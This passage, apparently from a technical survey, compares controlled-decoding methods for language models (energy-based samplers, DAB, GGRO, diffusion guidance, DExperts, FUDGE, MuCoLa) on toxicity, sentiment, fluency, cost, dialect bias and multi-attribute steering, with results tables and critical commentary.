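For the return move, the ratio is 3.1, so the sampler always accepts it. If the sampler accepted every proposal, the words would match with probability 0.704 in the long run. With the acceptance rule, they match with probability 0.881, which is the target probability.

Shrinking the step size would also remove the error in this example, but at α = 0.1 a word in a matching text would change about once every 1.3 billion steps. Du and colleagues proved that for quadratic energies like this one, the number of steps needed grows exponentially as the step size shrinks.

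Du and colleagues changed how the method measures distance for GPT-2, because a few dimensions of the model's embeddings vary so much that they dominated the distance penalty and led to many rejections. They also built a second sampler that changes one word at a time. It is more efficient once a sentence is mostly formed, because by then the first sampler rarely proposes more than one change at a time.

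### Whether correct samplers write better text

A sampler that converges to its target distribution doesn't necessarily produce better text than one that doesn't, since the latter may have biases that happen to help. Du and colleagues therefore tested both kinds.

They first sampled from GPT-2 with no constraint and compared the samples' energies with those of 2,000 ordinary GPT-2 texts. Their samplers quickly reached the right average energy. MuCoLa's energy fell at first but settled at the wrong level.

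Researchers tested controlled generation by fine-tuning GPT-2 on restaurant reviews and asking for reviews of seven types of food, such as Italian or Japanese. They generated 20 sentences per type with each method and used a separate classifier to check whether each sentence was about the right food. SVS, another gradient-based method, also converges to the wrong distribution on real language models.

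| Method | Right food | Perplexity | Distinct single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 12% | 5.1 | 0.40 |
| FUDGE | 30% | 5.6 | 0.39 |
| MuCoLa | 58% | 33.1 | 0.26 |
| SVS | 92% | 13.9 | 0.22 |
| Corrected sampler | 96% | 6.8 | 0.23 |
| Corrected sampler, then one word at a time | 99% | 5.2 | 0.20 |

The corrected samplers were better at both control and fluency. The perplexity result is partly to be expected, because the language model that measured fluency also supplied part of the energy, and a correct sampler should produce text to which this model assigns high probability. The test was also small, with 140 short sentences per method on a narrow subject. Still, MuCoLa aimed at the same kind of target distribution and did much worse, so correcting the sampler seems to have mattered here.

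### Guide tokens

*Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) presents DAB, which combines gradients with ordinary left-to-right generation. DAB builds on an earlier method, BOLT, which adds an adjustable vector to the logits at each position. BOLT generates a text, uses the gradient of the constraint to improve the vectors, and generates again. Each word depends on the vectors at earlier positions, so BOLT has to trace the gradient back through the whole generation process, which is slow.

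DAB replaces the vectors with a sequence of guide tokens, one for each position. The guide tokens have to satisfy the constraint but don't need to form a fluent sentence. DAB alternates between two steps:

1. Starting from the current text, it uses the constraint's gradient to draw a guide token for every position at once.
2. It writes a new text from left to right, lowering each token's logit in proportion to the squared distance between that token's embedding and the guide token's.

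Suppose the guide token after "She read the letter and" is "ignored", and its squared distances from "thanked", "insulted" and "ignored" are 2, 1 and 0. DAB rescales these distances to the same overall size as the logits and multiplies them by a weight, 1.05 in the sentiment test. Subtracting the results from the logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 gives −0.39, 0.30 and 0.50, so DAB writes "ignored". With half the weight, the logits become 0.80, 0.90 and 0.50, and DAB writes "insulted", a compromise between the guide token and the base model's top choice, "thanked". The weight falls towards the end of the text.

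Pynadath and Zhang compared DAB with earlier methods on GPT-2 Large. The table's sentiment column gives the average probability of positive sentiment according to a classifier trained on film reviews. The classifier that steered the text was trained on different data. The toxicity column gives average maximum toxicity on 1,000 prompts.

| Method | Sentiment | Perplexity | Toxicity | Perplexity | Keyword included | Perplexity |
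|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0.670 | 15.9 | 0.266 | 38.9 | 100% | 242.0 |
| MuCoLa | 0.899 | 34.8 | 0.269 | 58.0 | 100% | 475.3 |
| BOLT | 0.878 | 9.9 | 0.264 | 27.3 | 99.1% | 32.0 |
| DAB | 0.975 | 11.8 | 0.211 | 25.6 | 99.0% | 23.4 |

DAB had the best control of sentiment and toxicity, and its text was about as fluent as BOLT's. But DAB and BOLT had the same predicted probability of toxic text, 6.8%, so DAB's advantage on toxicity came from making the worst outputs milder. COLD and MuCoLa always included the keyword but wrote very unnatural text around it. MuCoLa's perplexity was 475, far above the 23.5 that Kumar and colleagues reported on CommonGen. The tasks differ, but a gap this large suggests that MuCoLa's fluency depends heavily on the setup.

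DAB processes about 23 tokens per second, compared with 9.5 for BOLT. DAB's figure includes the tokens in every draft. The sentiment test used 20 drafts per text, so DAB produced finished text at closer to one token per second.

DAB is designed to sample the text and the guide tokens from a joint distribution, but it departs from that distribution in several ways. The exact probability of a guide sequence depends on how likely it makes the current text, which takes too much computation to work out, so DAB takes a single gradient-based step from the current text. It doesn't apply the Metropolis–Hastings rule to this step. It also limits the choice at each position to the 100 to 250 tokens that the base model rates most likely, always picks the token with the highest adjusted logit, and returns the draft with the best constraint score. DAB is therefore a search for a good text, and its results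 are evidence that working with real tokens helps, but not that correct sampling does.

### Larger models

Some newer methods take the gradient from a reward model instead of a small classifier. SEA, from *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025), applies Langevin dynamics to the logits of a whole response, much as COLD does. Lin and Zhang (2026) found in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* that SEA often produced incoherent text. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SEA raised accuracy on a hard multiple-choice exam from 44.1% to 49.9% but lowered the helpfulness score from 8.03 to 7.34. With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the exam fell from 39.5% to 30.7%.

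Lin and Zhang's own method, GGRO, uses the gradient much more sparingly. It lets the base model write normally until the next-token distribution has high entropy, meaning that the probability is spread over many tokens. GGRO then inserts one token chosen with the reward model's gradient, and the base model continues from there. It tries several versions of each segment and keeps the one with the highest reward. At a typical setting, inserted tokens made up about 10% of the text.

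| Method (8B Llama model) | Successful attacks | Helpfulness | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 54.0% | 8.03 | 44.1% |
| Best of 64 responses | 34.3% | 8.67 | 52.5% |
| SEA | 42.2% | 7.34 | 49.9% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 8.75 | 54.0% |

In the attacks, someone writes the opening of a harmful answer and the model has to continue it. When Lin and Zhang removed the gradient and chose among ordinary segments, the attack success rate rose from 26% to 38%, but exam accuracy fell by only about one point. The gradient therefore helps most when the base model seldom produces a good continuation on its own. Drawing the inserted tokens at random, as DAB draws its guide tokens, often produced incoherent text, so GGRO always takes the top-ranked token. *OpenEBFM* (2026), which trains a language model around an energy function, also leaves out randomness, in its case the Langevin noise, because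 updates without noise were more stable in large-scale training.

Researchers have also applied the Metropolis–Hastings rule to current models, usually without gradients. They aim to improve reasoning by sampling from p_base(text)^α, with α above 1, which favours texts to which the model already gives high probability. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) explains that this differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and with B 40% of the time, followed by a single ending. At α = 2, sampling from the sharpened distribution over whole texts gives B 82% of the time. Sharpening each token by the same amount gives B only 31% of the time, because it ignores how A's probability is split among ten texts.

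The sampler in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) proposes a new text by picking a position at random, keeping the text before it and rewriting the rest. The acceptance rule ensures that the samples eventually follow the target distribution, but this may take too many steps to be practical. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, ran such a sampler for 400 steps. The log-probabilities of two continuations often differ by tens of units, so the sampler accepted almost only improvements and soon got stuck.

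Sequential Monte Carlo had a related problem. Within 64 tokens, the weights of its 64 drafts became so uneven that the drafts were equivalent to only about eight independent ones. The method still raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on competition mathematics from 63.1% with a low temperature to 70.6%. But keeping the most probable drafts every 64 tokens gave 70.0%, so most of the gain seems to come from selecting probable text rather than sampling correctly from the target distribution.

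Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the target much more closely. The chat version of Qwen reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for sequential Monte Carlo, but a small Phi model reached 43.6%, compared with 46.6%. The original Qwen model began giving answers that were far too short, because short texts tend to have higher probabilities than long ones. The inexact samplers had avoided this problem only because they never reached the target. Du and colleagues' corrected samplers did well partly because their target, a fine-tuned model combined with a classifier, accurately described the text they wanted.

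### Guiding diffusion language models

Diffusion language models are another way to steer a whole text at once. Models such as LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B start with a row of masks, placeholders for tokens. At each step, the model predicts a distribution for every masked position, fills in the positions where its predictions are most certain, and predicts the rest again. In the usual setup, filled-in tokens stay fixed, so these models can fill in tokens in any order but don't keep revising them as COLD does.

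The simplest kind of guidance compares two predictions from the same model. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* uses the formula

logits = z_without + (γ + 1)(z_with − z_without)

where z_with and z_without are the logits with and without the prompt, and γ sets the strength. This has the same form as DeRa, with the prompt taking the place of tuning. To get the prediction without the prompt, one method described in *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the prompt's tokens with masks. The best strength may change as the text takes shape, so *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) trains a small separate network to choose γ while LLaDA's own weights stay fixed.

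Guidance towards an external reward brings back the problem of soft tokens, because a reward model needs a complete text and most positions are still masked. Filling each masked position with a soft token gives an exact gradient, but the reward model wasn't trained on such blends and may score them inaccurately. Another option is to fill the positions with sampled tokens and apply the resulting gradient as if they were blends. The reward model then scores real words, but the gradient doesn't match the probabilities it is supposed to adjust.

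*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) mixes the sampled token with the blend. The sampled token's share at each position is the entropy of the prediction divided by its maximum possible value. In the letter example, with its three-word vocabulary, the entropy is 0.953 out of a maximum of 1.099, so the input is 87% sampled token and 13% blend. When the model is nearly certain, the input is almost entirely blend, but that blend is already close to a real token. Tejaswi and colleagues report that this outperforms the previous best method, which used sampled tokens alone.

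The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Filling in one token changes both the model's predictions and the reward gradient, so careful guidance recomputes both for every token, often with a reward model as large as the diffusion model. Without guidance, diffusion models save time by filling in several tokens at once. Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) found in *FastGuide* that guidance makes this riskier, because it changes each position separately and the chosen words may not fit together. They looked at the two tokens that the model would fill in together at each step. The share of prompts with at least one pair in which the first token made the second much less likely was 58% without guidance and 90% with it.

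Thaker and colleagues compute the gradient once for a group of positions and reuse it as they fill these in one at a time, updating the diffusion model's predictions after each token. If the model is no longer confident about a position, they leave it masked for a later step. This made guided generation up to 4.4 times as fast, with similar reward scores.

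## Control, fluency, cost and side effects compared on the same tests

Results from separate experiments rarely show which method is better, because they depend heavily on the prompts, the base model and the scorer. Kumar and colleagues covered all three families in one comparison, testing MuCoLa against FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts on the standard toxicity test, with 10,000 non-toxic prompts and GPT-2 Large as the base model. They also included DAPT, which is GPT-2 trained further on the least toxic 2% of a collection of web pages.

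### The shared toxicity table

| Method | Toxicity probability | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct single tokens | Distinct pairs | Distinct triples | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.45 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 88.3% |
| FUDGE | 0.371 | 0.437 | 12.97 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 88.5% |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.428 | 31.21 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 91.2% |
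| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60.03 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 85.5% |
| DExperts | 0.118 | 0.302 | 38.20 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 89.8% |
| MuCoLa | 0.088 | 0.308 | 29.92 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 88.2% |

The grammar column gives the share of continuations that a separate classifier accepted as fluent English. MuCoLa had the lowest toxicity probability, and its perplexity stayed closest to the base model's. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to its energy function, which depends only on the base model's probabilities once a text satisfies the constraint.

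MuCoLa's lead over DExperts is weaker than it looks. The toxicity, perplexity and diversity figures that Kumar and colleagues report for GPT-2, DAPT, GeDi and DExperts are identical to those Liu and colleagues published a year earlier, so Kumar and colleagues seem to have copied them and run only FUDGE and MuCoLa themselves. Jigsaw retrains Perspective, the toxicity scorer, without notice, so a different version may have scored the new outputs. The difference between 0.118 for DExperts and 0.088 for MuCoLa is 300 prompts out of 10,000, which is too many to attribute to chance, but a retrained scorer could produce it. On average maximum toxicity, DExperts is slightly ahead.

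The DExperts row also comes from the version with small auxiliary models. The version with large ones had a toxicity probability of 0.128 and a perplexity of 32.41, which removes most of MuCoLa's advantage in fluency.

Human annotators saw almost no difference in toxicity between MuCoLa and DExperts. Kumar and colleagues showed them two pairs of continuations for each of 200 prompts. The annotators favoured MuCoLa on toxicity in 8.5% of judgments and DExperts in 9.5%, and rated the two equal in the rest. The methods also tied on fluency, and MuCoLa was slightly better at staying on topic.

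MuCoLa seems to lose little fluency as its control gets stronger. When Kumar and colleagues tightened the limit on the classifier's toxicity probability from 0.5 to 0.01 on 100 prompts, the toxicity probability measured in the test fell from 0.268 to 0.094, and perplexity fell from 32.1 to 28.8. DExperts and FUDGE both lose fluency as control gets stronger. But if MuCoLa's sampler fails to settle on a text after several restarts, it returns an ordinary unsteered one, a fallback the other two methods lack.

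How carefully researchers tune a baseline can affect its results more than the method does. In Liu and colleagues' test, PPLM lowered the toxicity probability only from 0.520 to 0.518. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that Gehman and colleagues had measured a fall from 0.48 to 0.17 with a smaller GPT-2. Liu and colleagues had to retrain PPLM's classifier for the larger model, and they tuned its settings on only twenty prompts because PPLM is slow.

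Welbl and colleagues also tried a much simpler method on their own 1.4-billion-parameter model. For each continuation, they drew up to four drafts and kept the first that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring draft if none qualified. On non-toxic prompts, this cut toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.05, an 89% reduction. The reductions in the shared table are 83% for MuCoLa and 77% for DExperts, although the base models differ.

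Filtering does well here because only a few percent of continuations after such prompts are toxic, so four drafts nearly always include a non-toxic one. It takes at most four times as much generation as usual, plus the time to run the classifier. Non-toxic drafts are scarcer after toxic prompts, and there the same filter only reduced toxicity probability from 0.87 to 0.31.

### When low perplexity is a bad sign

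Kumar and colleagues want text that resembles the base model's apart from the toxicity, so they rank methods by how close their perplexity is to the base model's. They warn that very low perplexity can come from repetition and from using only common words. FUDGE's perplexity of 13 is half the base model's, so it does not count as the best fluency in the table. FUDGE also used the fewest distinct tokens, which fits their explanation of low perplexity.

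FUDGE's text is still as grammatical as the base model's. In another test, one of its continuations of "Once upon a time" introduces a man named John who sits in a diner with his friend Paul. The English is correct but rather plain. Steering may not be the cause of the plainness, because choosing from a narrower set of candidate tokens would also make the text plainer.

Perplexity is the exponential of an average, so ratios are more informative than differences. FUDGE's perplexity is 0.51 times the base model's, MuCoLa's 1.18 times, DExperts' 1.50 times and GeDi's 2.36 times. FUDGE is about 13 points below the base model and DExperts about 13 above, but halving perplexity is a bigger change than raising it by half. The original table's caption gives the unsteered perplexity as 38.6, but that figure is from the sentiment test and shouldn't be used here. It would make DExperts, at 38.2, seem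 to match the base model almost exactly.

MuCoLa shows the same symptom in longer texts. In 50-token continuations steered towards positive sentiment, one version lowered perplexity from 36.3 without steering to 15.3, and the share of distinct pairs from 0.92 to 0.68. In one of these texts, the narrator professes to love *The Big Lebowski* and soon begins to say so again.

High averages can mislead too. In Liu and colleagues' sentiment test, PPLM's average perplexity was 142, which they attributed to occasional texts with extremely high values. If 99 texts score 30 and one degenerate text scores 11,000, the average is about 140. The average alone doesn't distinguish a method that makes every text worse from one that ruins one text in a hundred.

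Ranking methods by perplexity can give the opposite order from human ratings of fluency. On the keyword task, MuCoLa's text had lower perplexity than NeuroLogic's, but human raters found it less fluent. One MuCoLa output, "The jump leash is great for dog beach for hold down the kennel", contains all five required words, so it counts as a complete success.

For a stricter measure, Pynadath and Zhang had GPT-4o write sentences that used each keyword sensibly, then measured how similar the generated texts were to those sentences. COLD and MuCoLa, which never missed a keyword, scored lowest, although all methods scored between 0.81 and 0.83. The methods differed more in grammar. A classifier gave COLD's texts an average probability of 0.21 of being grammatical, MuCoLa's 0.25 and DAB's 0.73.

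### Three classifiers, one set of texts

To test sentiment control, Kumar and colleagues used each method to generate 20 continuations of 20 tokens for each of 15 prompts. They scored these outputs with three classifiers, one trained on film reviews, one on Yelp reviews and one on 15 datasets. The second column in the table below gives the data used to train the steering models.

| Method | Steering data | Positive: film classifier | Positive: Yelp classifier | Positive: broad classifier | Perplexity |
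|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | none | 46.7% | 47.7% | 61.3% | 38.6 |
| FUDGE | film | 67.6% | 63.0% | 79.3% | 10.3 |
| GeDi | film | 99.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 268.7 |
| DExperts | film | 91.2% | 83.4% | 95.4% | 55.4 |
| DExperts | Yelp | 81.1% | 85.8% | 92.5% | 95.9 |
| MuCoLa, one classifier | Yelp | 83.0% | 83.6% | 83.0% | 32.2 |
| MuCoLa, two classifiers | both | 93.7% | 91.0% | 96.0% | 28.9 |

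The unsteered texts are 47% positive according to one classifier and 61% according to another. The choice of classifier also affects comparisons between methods. DExperts trained on film reviews and MuCoLa trained on Yelp are tied according to the Yelp classifier, but DExperts leads by 12 points according to the broad classifier.

A classifier tends to favor the vocabulary of its own training data, which gives an advantage to methods trained on similar data. For example, the version of DExperts trained on film reviews scores better with the film classifier, while the version trained on Yelp scores better with the Yelp classifier. Kumar and colleagues trust the broad classifier most because it was trained on the most data.

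GeDi scores highest on all three classifiers, but its perplexity is seven times the base model's. MuCoLa with two classifiers has the best balance in the table, although each row is based on only 300 texts, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance.

### Run times

Published run times use different units, base models and hardware, so the slowdown relative to the unsteered model is the most useful figure.

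| Method | Time | Unsteered | Slowdown | Base model and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, small auxiliary models | 0.186 s per continuation | 0.094 s | 2.0 times | GPT-2 Large, one Quadro 6000 |
| DExperts, large auxiliary models | 0.334 s per continuation | 0.094 s | 3.6 times | same |
| GeDi | 0.276 s per continuation | 0.094 s | 2.9 times | same |
| PPLM | 25.39 s per continuation | 0.094 s | 270 times | same |
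| GeDi, its own test | 0.095 s per token | 0.060 s | 1.6 times | GPT-2 XL, GPU not named |
| PPLM, GeDi's test | 3.1 s per token | 0.060 s | 52 times | same |
| MuCoLa | not given | not given | 15 to 20 times | GPU not named |
| COLD | 33.6 s per sample | not given | not given | GPT-2 XL, one Quadro GV100, batches of 32 |

The first four rows come from Liu and colleagues, who timed continuations of up to 20 tokens on a single machine. GeDi looks slower in their test than in the *GeDi* paper, probably in part because they steered GPT-2 Large, which is half the size of the GPT-2 XL used in *GeDi*. With a smaller main model, the auxiliary model accounts for a larger share of the computation.

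Model size alone doesn't predict generation time. The two small auxiliary models in DExperts add about a third to the parameter count but double the time. A likely reason is that each model runs its layers one after another, so a model a sixth of the size isn't six times as fast. The three models don't depend on one another within a step, so a user with several GPUs could run them in parallel, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

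MuCoLa's slowdown probably depends on the length of the text. The method needs up to 250 rounds, each with a forward and a backward pass through the model, while ordinary decoding needs one forward pass per token.

COLD's 33.6 seconds is for rewriting a story's ending, a task with 20-token texts. With the smaller GPT-2 Medium, it took 22.7 seconds. Each finished ending requires 32 drafts, so if the 33.6 seconds covers only one draft, an ending takes about 18 minutes of computation. Even if it covers all 32, COLD takes about 100 times as long as DExperts with large auxiliary models, though on a different GPU and with a larger base model. Looking ahead doesn't have to be slow, since TRACE does it while adding only about 10% to generation time.

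### Toxicity scores and human judgement

Welbl and colleagues tested whether lower Perspective scores mean less toxic text by asking people to rate 300 texts from each version of their model, with at least three raters per text. Average human ratings and average Perspective scores fell together, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after strong detoxification, raters often disagreed with Perspective about texts it still scored as highly toxic.

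We would expect this from any imperfect classifier as toxic text becomes rare. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 3% of texts are toxic, about 55% of its flags are correct. If detoxification reduces that share to 0.3%, only about 11% are correct. Most of the remaining score then comes from harmless texts wrongly flagged, and a method that lowers the score further may only be avoiding those errors.

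Some of the mistakes come from the test's design. Cutting off every continuation after 20 tokens can leave too little context to judge, and it can split a word, leaving a piece that looks like a swearword. Welbl and colleagues found that human ratings and Perspective tended to agree more on longer texts. Perspective was also trained on people's comments in online discussions, not on text written by language models.

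Welbl and colleagues point out that a Perspective score estimates the chance that a text is toxic, not how toxic it is. A text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily worse than one that scores 0.5. A lower average maximum toxicity therefore means that the highest-scoring continuations have, on average, a lower estimated chance of being toxic, but they may or may not be milder.

### Worse text for minority dialects

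Detoxification can also make a model worse at predicting harmless text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied DAPT, PPLM and GeDi to GPT-2 Medium and measured the resulting models' perplexity on non-toxic tweets. They compared tweets in African-American English with equivalents in what they call White-Aligned English, and also collected tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

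Perplexity rose on all the non-toxic tweets, but most on those in African-American English and those that mention minorities. PPLM, for example, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets with identity terms. Part of the overall increase is probably because the steering models were trained on online comments rather than tweets, but that doesn't explain why the increase was so uneven.

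Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. As Xu and colleagues raised GeDi's control strength, ω, the ratio reached almost 400. For their main comparison, they set ω to 0.3 because the usual value of 30 gave nearly infinite perplexities.

They then had the models continue 50 prompts in each dialect and asked crowd workers to compare the results with plain GPT-2's. This test also included filtering, which keeps the least toxic of ten drafts. All four methods reduced toxicity, but their text was consistently worse after prompts in African-American English, and especially less relevant to the topic. Workers preferred GeDi's text for relevance half as often after those prompts as after White-Aligned ones.

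Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments name minority groups in order to attack them. A model trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and the names of those groups as signs of toxicity in themselves.

Xu and colleagues didn't test DExperts or MuCoLa, but the steering models for both were trained on the same collection of comments and could easily have the same bias. If the anti-expert gives a dialect spelling three times the probability that the expert does, DExperts at α = 2 divides that spelling's weight by nine each time it could appear. The standard toxicity test wouldn't penalize this. Liu and colleagues note that toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in text by or about minorities, so a method that avoids such text may even score better on Perspective.

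Welbl and colleagues found similar losses across a wider range of models and data, both for texts about marginalised groups and for texts in their dialects. One of their methods was to remove toxic documents before training, so the problem is not specific to controlled decoding. Switching from steering to retraining would probably not remove the bias if the developer kept the same labels.

### Which methods work through an API

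The methods also differ in how much access to the base model they need. This determines whether someone can use them on a commercial model that runs on a company's servers.

| Access | Methods it allows |
|---|---|
| Finished texts only | Rejection sampling, best-of-K, filtering |
| Also continuing a given prefix | Block-wise selection, sequential Monte Carlo |
| Also log-probabilities of the likeliest next tokens | DExperts, GeDi and FUDGE, limited to those tokens |
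| The model's weights | PPLM, COLD, MuCoLa, DAB |

Steering through an API's log-probabilities is possible but awkward. The user's program has to request the probabilities for one token, reweight them, choose a token and send back the text with that token added, so a 200-token reply takes 200 requests. The program can also choose only among the tokens that the API returns. In the letter example, if the API returned only the top two tokens, the program could not choose "ignored", however strongly the auxiliary models favoured it.

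An API might instead accept a fixed bonus or penalty for each token, applied throughout the reply. This can ban or encourage a word, but it can't adapt to the preceding text. Gehman and colleagues' fixed toxicity scores had the same weakness.

PPLM and the energy-based methods require access to the base model's weights. PPLM, COLD and MuCoLa need gradients that pass through the base model. DAB needs gradients only from the classifier, but like MuCoLa it requires a classifier built on the base model's token embeddings, so changing the base model may require training a new classifier.

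Access can also change from one model to the next, so a program that relies on log-probabilities may stop working after an upgrade. Generating several replies and keeping the best one works with any model that returns text, but the model must generate every reply in full.

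## Why one score per attribute fails when a text must meet several demands

People rarely want only one thing from a text. A reply to a customer may have to be polite, short, relevant and correct. Yet most tests of controlled decoding steer one attribute at a time, and the formula that the three families share makes further demands hard to add. Each method aims, at least roughly, at

p(text) ∝ p_base(text) × exp(λ × s(text))

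where s is a single number for each text and λ is the control strength. The score is a log ratio of two models in DExperts and the log of a predicted chance in FUDGE, and it comes from the constraint terms of the energy in COLD and MuCoLa. Someone with several aims must first fold them into one number, usually by adding weighted scores.

A weighted sum of attribute scores can fail to pick an acceptable compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose three drafts score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two attributes, and the user needs at least 3 on both. Only the third draft meets both requirements, but no positive weights rank it first. With equal weights of 1, it totals 8 while each of the others totals 10, and unequal weights favor one of the lopsided drafts even more.

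The original methods allowed for several aims. FUDGE used three predictors for its couplets, COLD's energy had up to four terms, and MuCoLa combined two sentiment classifiers. Liu and colleagues mention in a footnote that DExperts could add or subtract the logits of several experts and anti-experts, but they didn't test this. Scores are easy to add, but the sum may not represent what the user wants.

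### Multiplying predictions that aren't independent

Yang and Klein combine predictors by adding their log-probabilities, which is the same as multiplying the predicted probabilities. Bayes' rule justifies this only if the attributes are independent given the prefix, meaning that learning whether the finished text has one attribute reveals nothing about whether it has another. Yang and Klein judged metre, rhyme and sentence endings to be roughly independent, but conceded that the assumption "may be imperfect" for topic words. It is surely wrong for topic words, because a story that mentions a rocket is more likely than most to mention an orbit.

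In the letter example, FUDGE's predicted chances of a positive text were 0.9 after "thanked", 0.2 after "insulted" and 0.6 after "ignored". Suppose a user asks for a text that is both positive and cheerful, and that every positive text is cheerful and vice versa. The chance of both is still 0.9 after "thanked", so the second demand should change nothing. But multiplying the predictions for the two attributes gives 0.81, 0.04 and 0.36, which raises the probability of "thanked" from 0.779 to 0.886.

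| Token | Base probability | Positive | Positive × cheerful | Positive × negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thanked | 0.547 | 0.779 | 0.886 | 0.374 |
| insulted | 0.331 | 0.105 | 0.026 | 0.403 |
| ignored | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.088 | 0.223 |

Counting the same evidence twice has the same effect as doubling the control strength. The same would happen in DExperts, where two identical pairs of auxiliary models at α = 1 are equivalent to one pair at α = 2, which raises the probability of "thanked" from 0.899 to 0.969.

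The last column shows the opposite case, in which the user asks for a text that is both positive and negative. No such text exists, so the true chance of success is zero after every word. But the product after "thanked" is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and after "ignored" it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The decoder rescales these products to add up to one and continues generating. It nearly doubles the probability of "ignored" because the product of a probability and its complement is largest near one half, so the rule favours words that leave the sentiment undecided.

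More accurate predictors would not fix the error that comes from multiplying separate predictions. If each of two attributes has a chance of 0.5, the chance of getting both can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the separate predictions don't determine which. Each predictor averages over possible continuations separately, and the product of two averages generally differs from the average of the product. On finished texts with clear-cut attributes, every chance is 1 or 0 and multiplying is correct, so methods that score whole texts avoid this error.

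Most pairs of attributes fall between these extremes. *Palette of Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of combining a formal model with one that speaks in a child's tone. The second model is also informal, so combining them weakens the formality the user asked for. *C³TG* (2025) reports that emotion, style, tone, topic and toxicity depend on one another to varying degrees, so steering one strongly can raise or lower the others.

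### What a second attribute costs

In *ECO Decoding*, Shin, Kim and Ko (2025) measured the effect in chatbots that had to express a given emotion, such as happiness, and perform a given dialogue act, such as asking a question. Besides FUDGE, they tested Director, which adds a classifier to the language model's last layer, and DASC, which assigns attribute meanings to individual tokens. For each method, they adjusted the control strength until the replies were about as grammatical as the unsteered model's. They then used separate classifiers to measure the percentage of replies with the requested attribute.

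| Method, model and dataset | Emotion alone | Emotion, with both | Dialogue act alone | Dialogue act, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE, DialoGPT 176M, DailyDialog | 77.0 | 66.2 | 41.1 | 44.2 |
| Director, DialoGPT 176M, DailyDialog | 79.9 | 80.5 | 71.0 | 60.7 |
| DASC, DialoGPT 176M, DailyDialog | 74.7 | 75.2 | 42.6 | 51.2 |
| Director, DialoGPT 176M, MultiWOZ | 74.0 | 63.6 | 67.3 | 49.3 |
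| Director, Llama 2 7B, MultiWOZ | 65.7 | 59.6 | 40.9 | 23.9 |

In four of the five rows, the score for at least one attribute fell. The dialogue-act scores rose for FUDGE and DASC, and Shin and colleagues suspect this happened because the grammar target was lower in the combined test, which left room for stronger control. Llama 2 lost accuracy on both attributes, so the problem isn't confined to very small models, though Llama 2 dates from 2023.

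Earlier work on GPT-2-era methods suggests that some combinations of attributes are hard to control because they occur in few natural sentences. In *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2022), the methods used for comparison lost between 0.7 and 33 points per attribute when they had to control several at once. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) reports losses in sentiment and topic control for every method it tested, but hardly any in detoxification, since a text on almost any topic can be polite. GeDi lost fluency as well as control.

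### Weights as exchange rates

When a method adds two scores, their weights determine how much fluency, for example, it trades for a given gain in the sentiment score. These weights are hard to choose because the scores come in different units. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so differences between drafts tend to grow with length, while a classifier gives one score for the whole text, whatever its length. Weights that balance the two at 20 tokens will therefore tend to favour fluency at 40. Qin and colleagues chose COLD's weights by trying them on a development set, and Kumar and colleagues introduced MuCoLa's limits partly to avoid choosing such weights.

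Even when two scores are both probabilities, they may not be comparable. Suppose the letter must be positive and also suspenseful. One suspense predictor gives "thanked", "insulted" and "ignored" probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, and another ranks them in the same order but gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying the first predictor's probabilities into the FUDGE rule leaves "thanked" far ahead at 0.751. With the second, "thanked" falls to 0.332 and "ignored" leads with 0.445. The predictor with more extreme probabilities has more influence, whether or not those probabilities are accurate. Shin and colleagues blame such differences in scale and calibration for much of the loss when they combine attributes.

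No single setting suits every prompt either. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, consider a political question to which the base model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user prefers the neutral answer by one unit of reward. With β = 1, the best KL-regularised distribution gives the neutral answer a probability of only 0.23. Widening the gap to three units raises this to 0.69. But on another prompt, where the base model gave the neutral answer half the time, a gap of 0.8 would reach 0.69 and a gap of three would give 0.95. With several attributes, each weight has this problem and may need a different correction.

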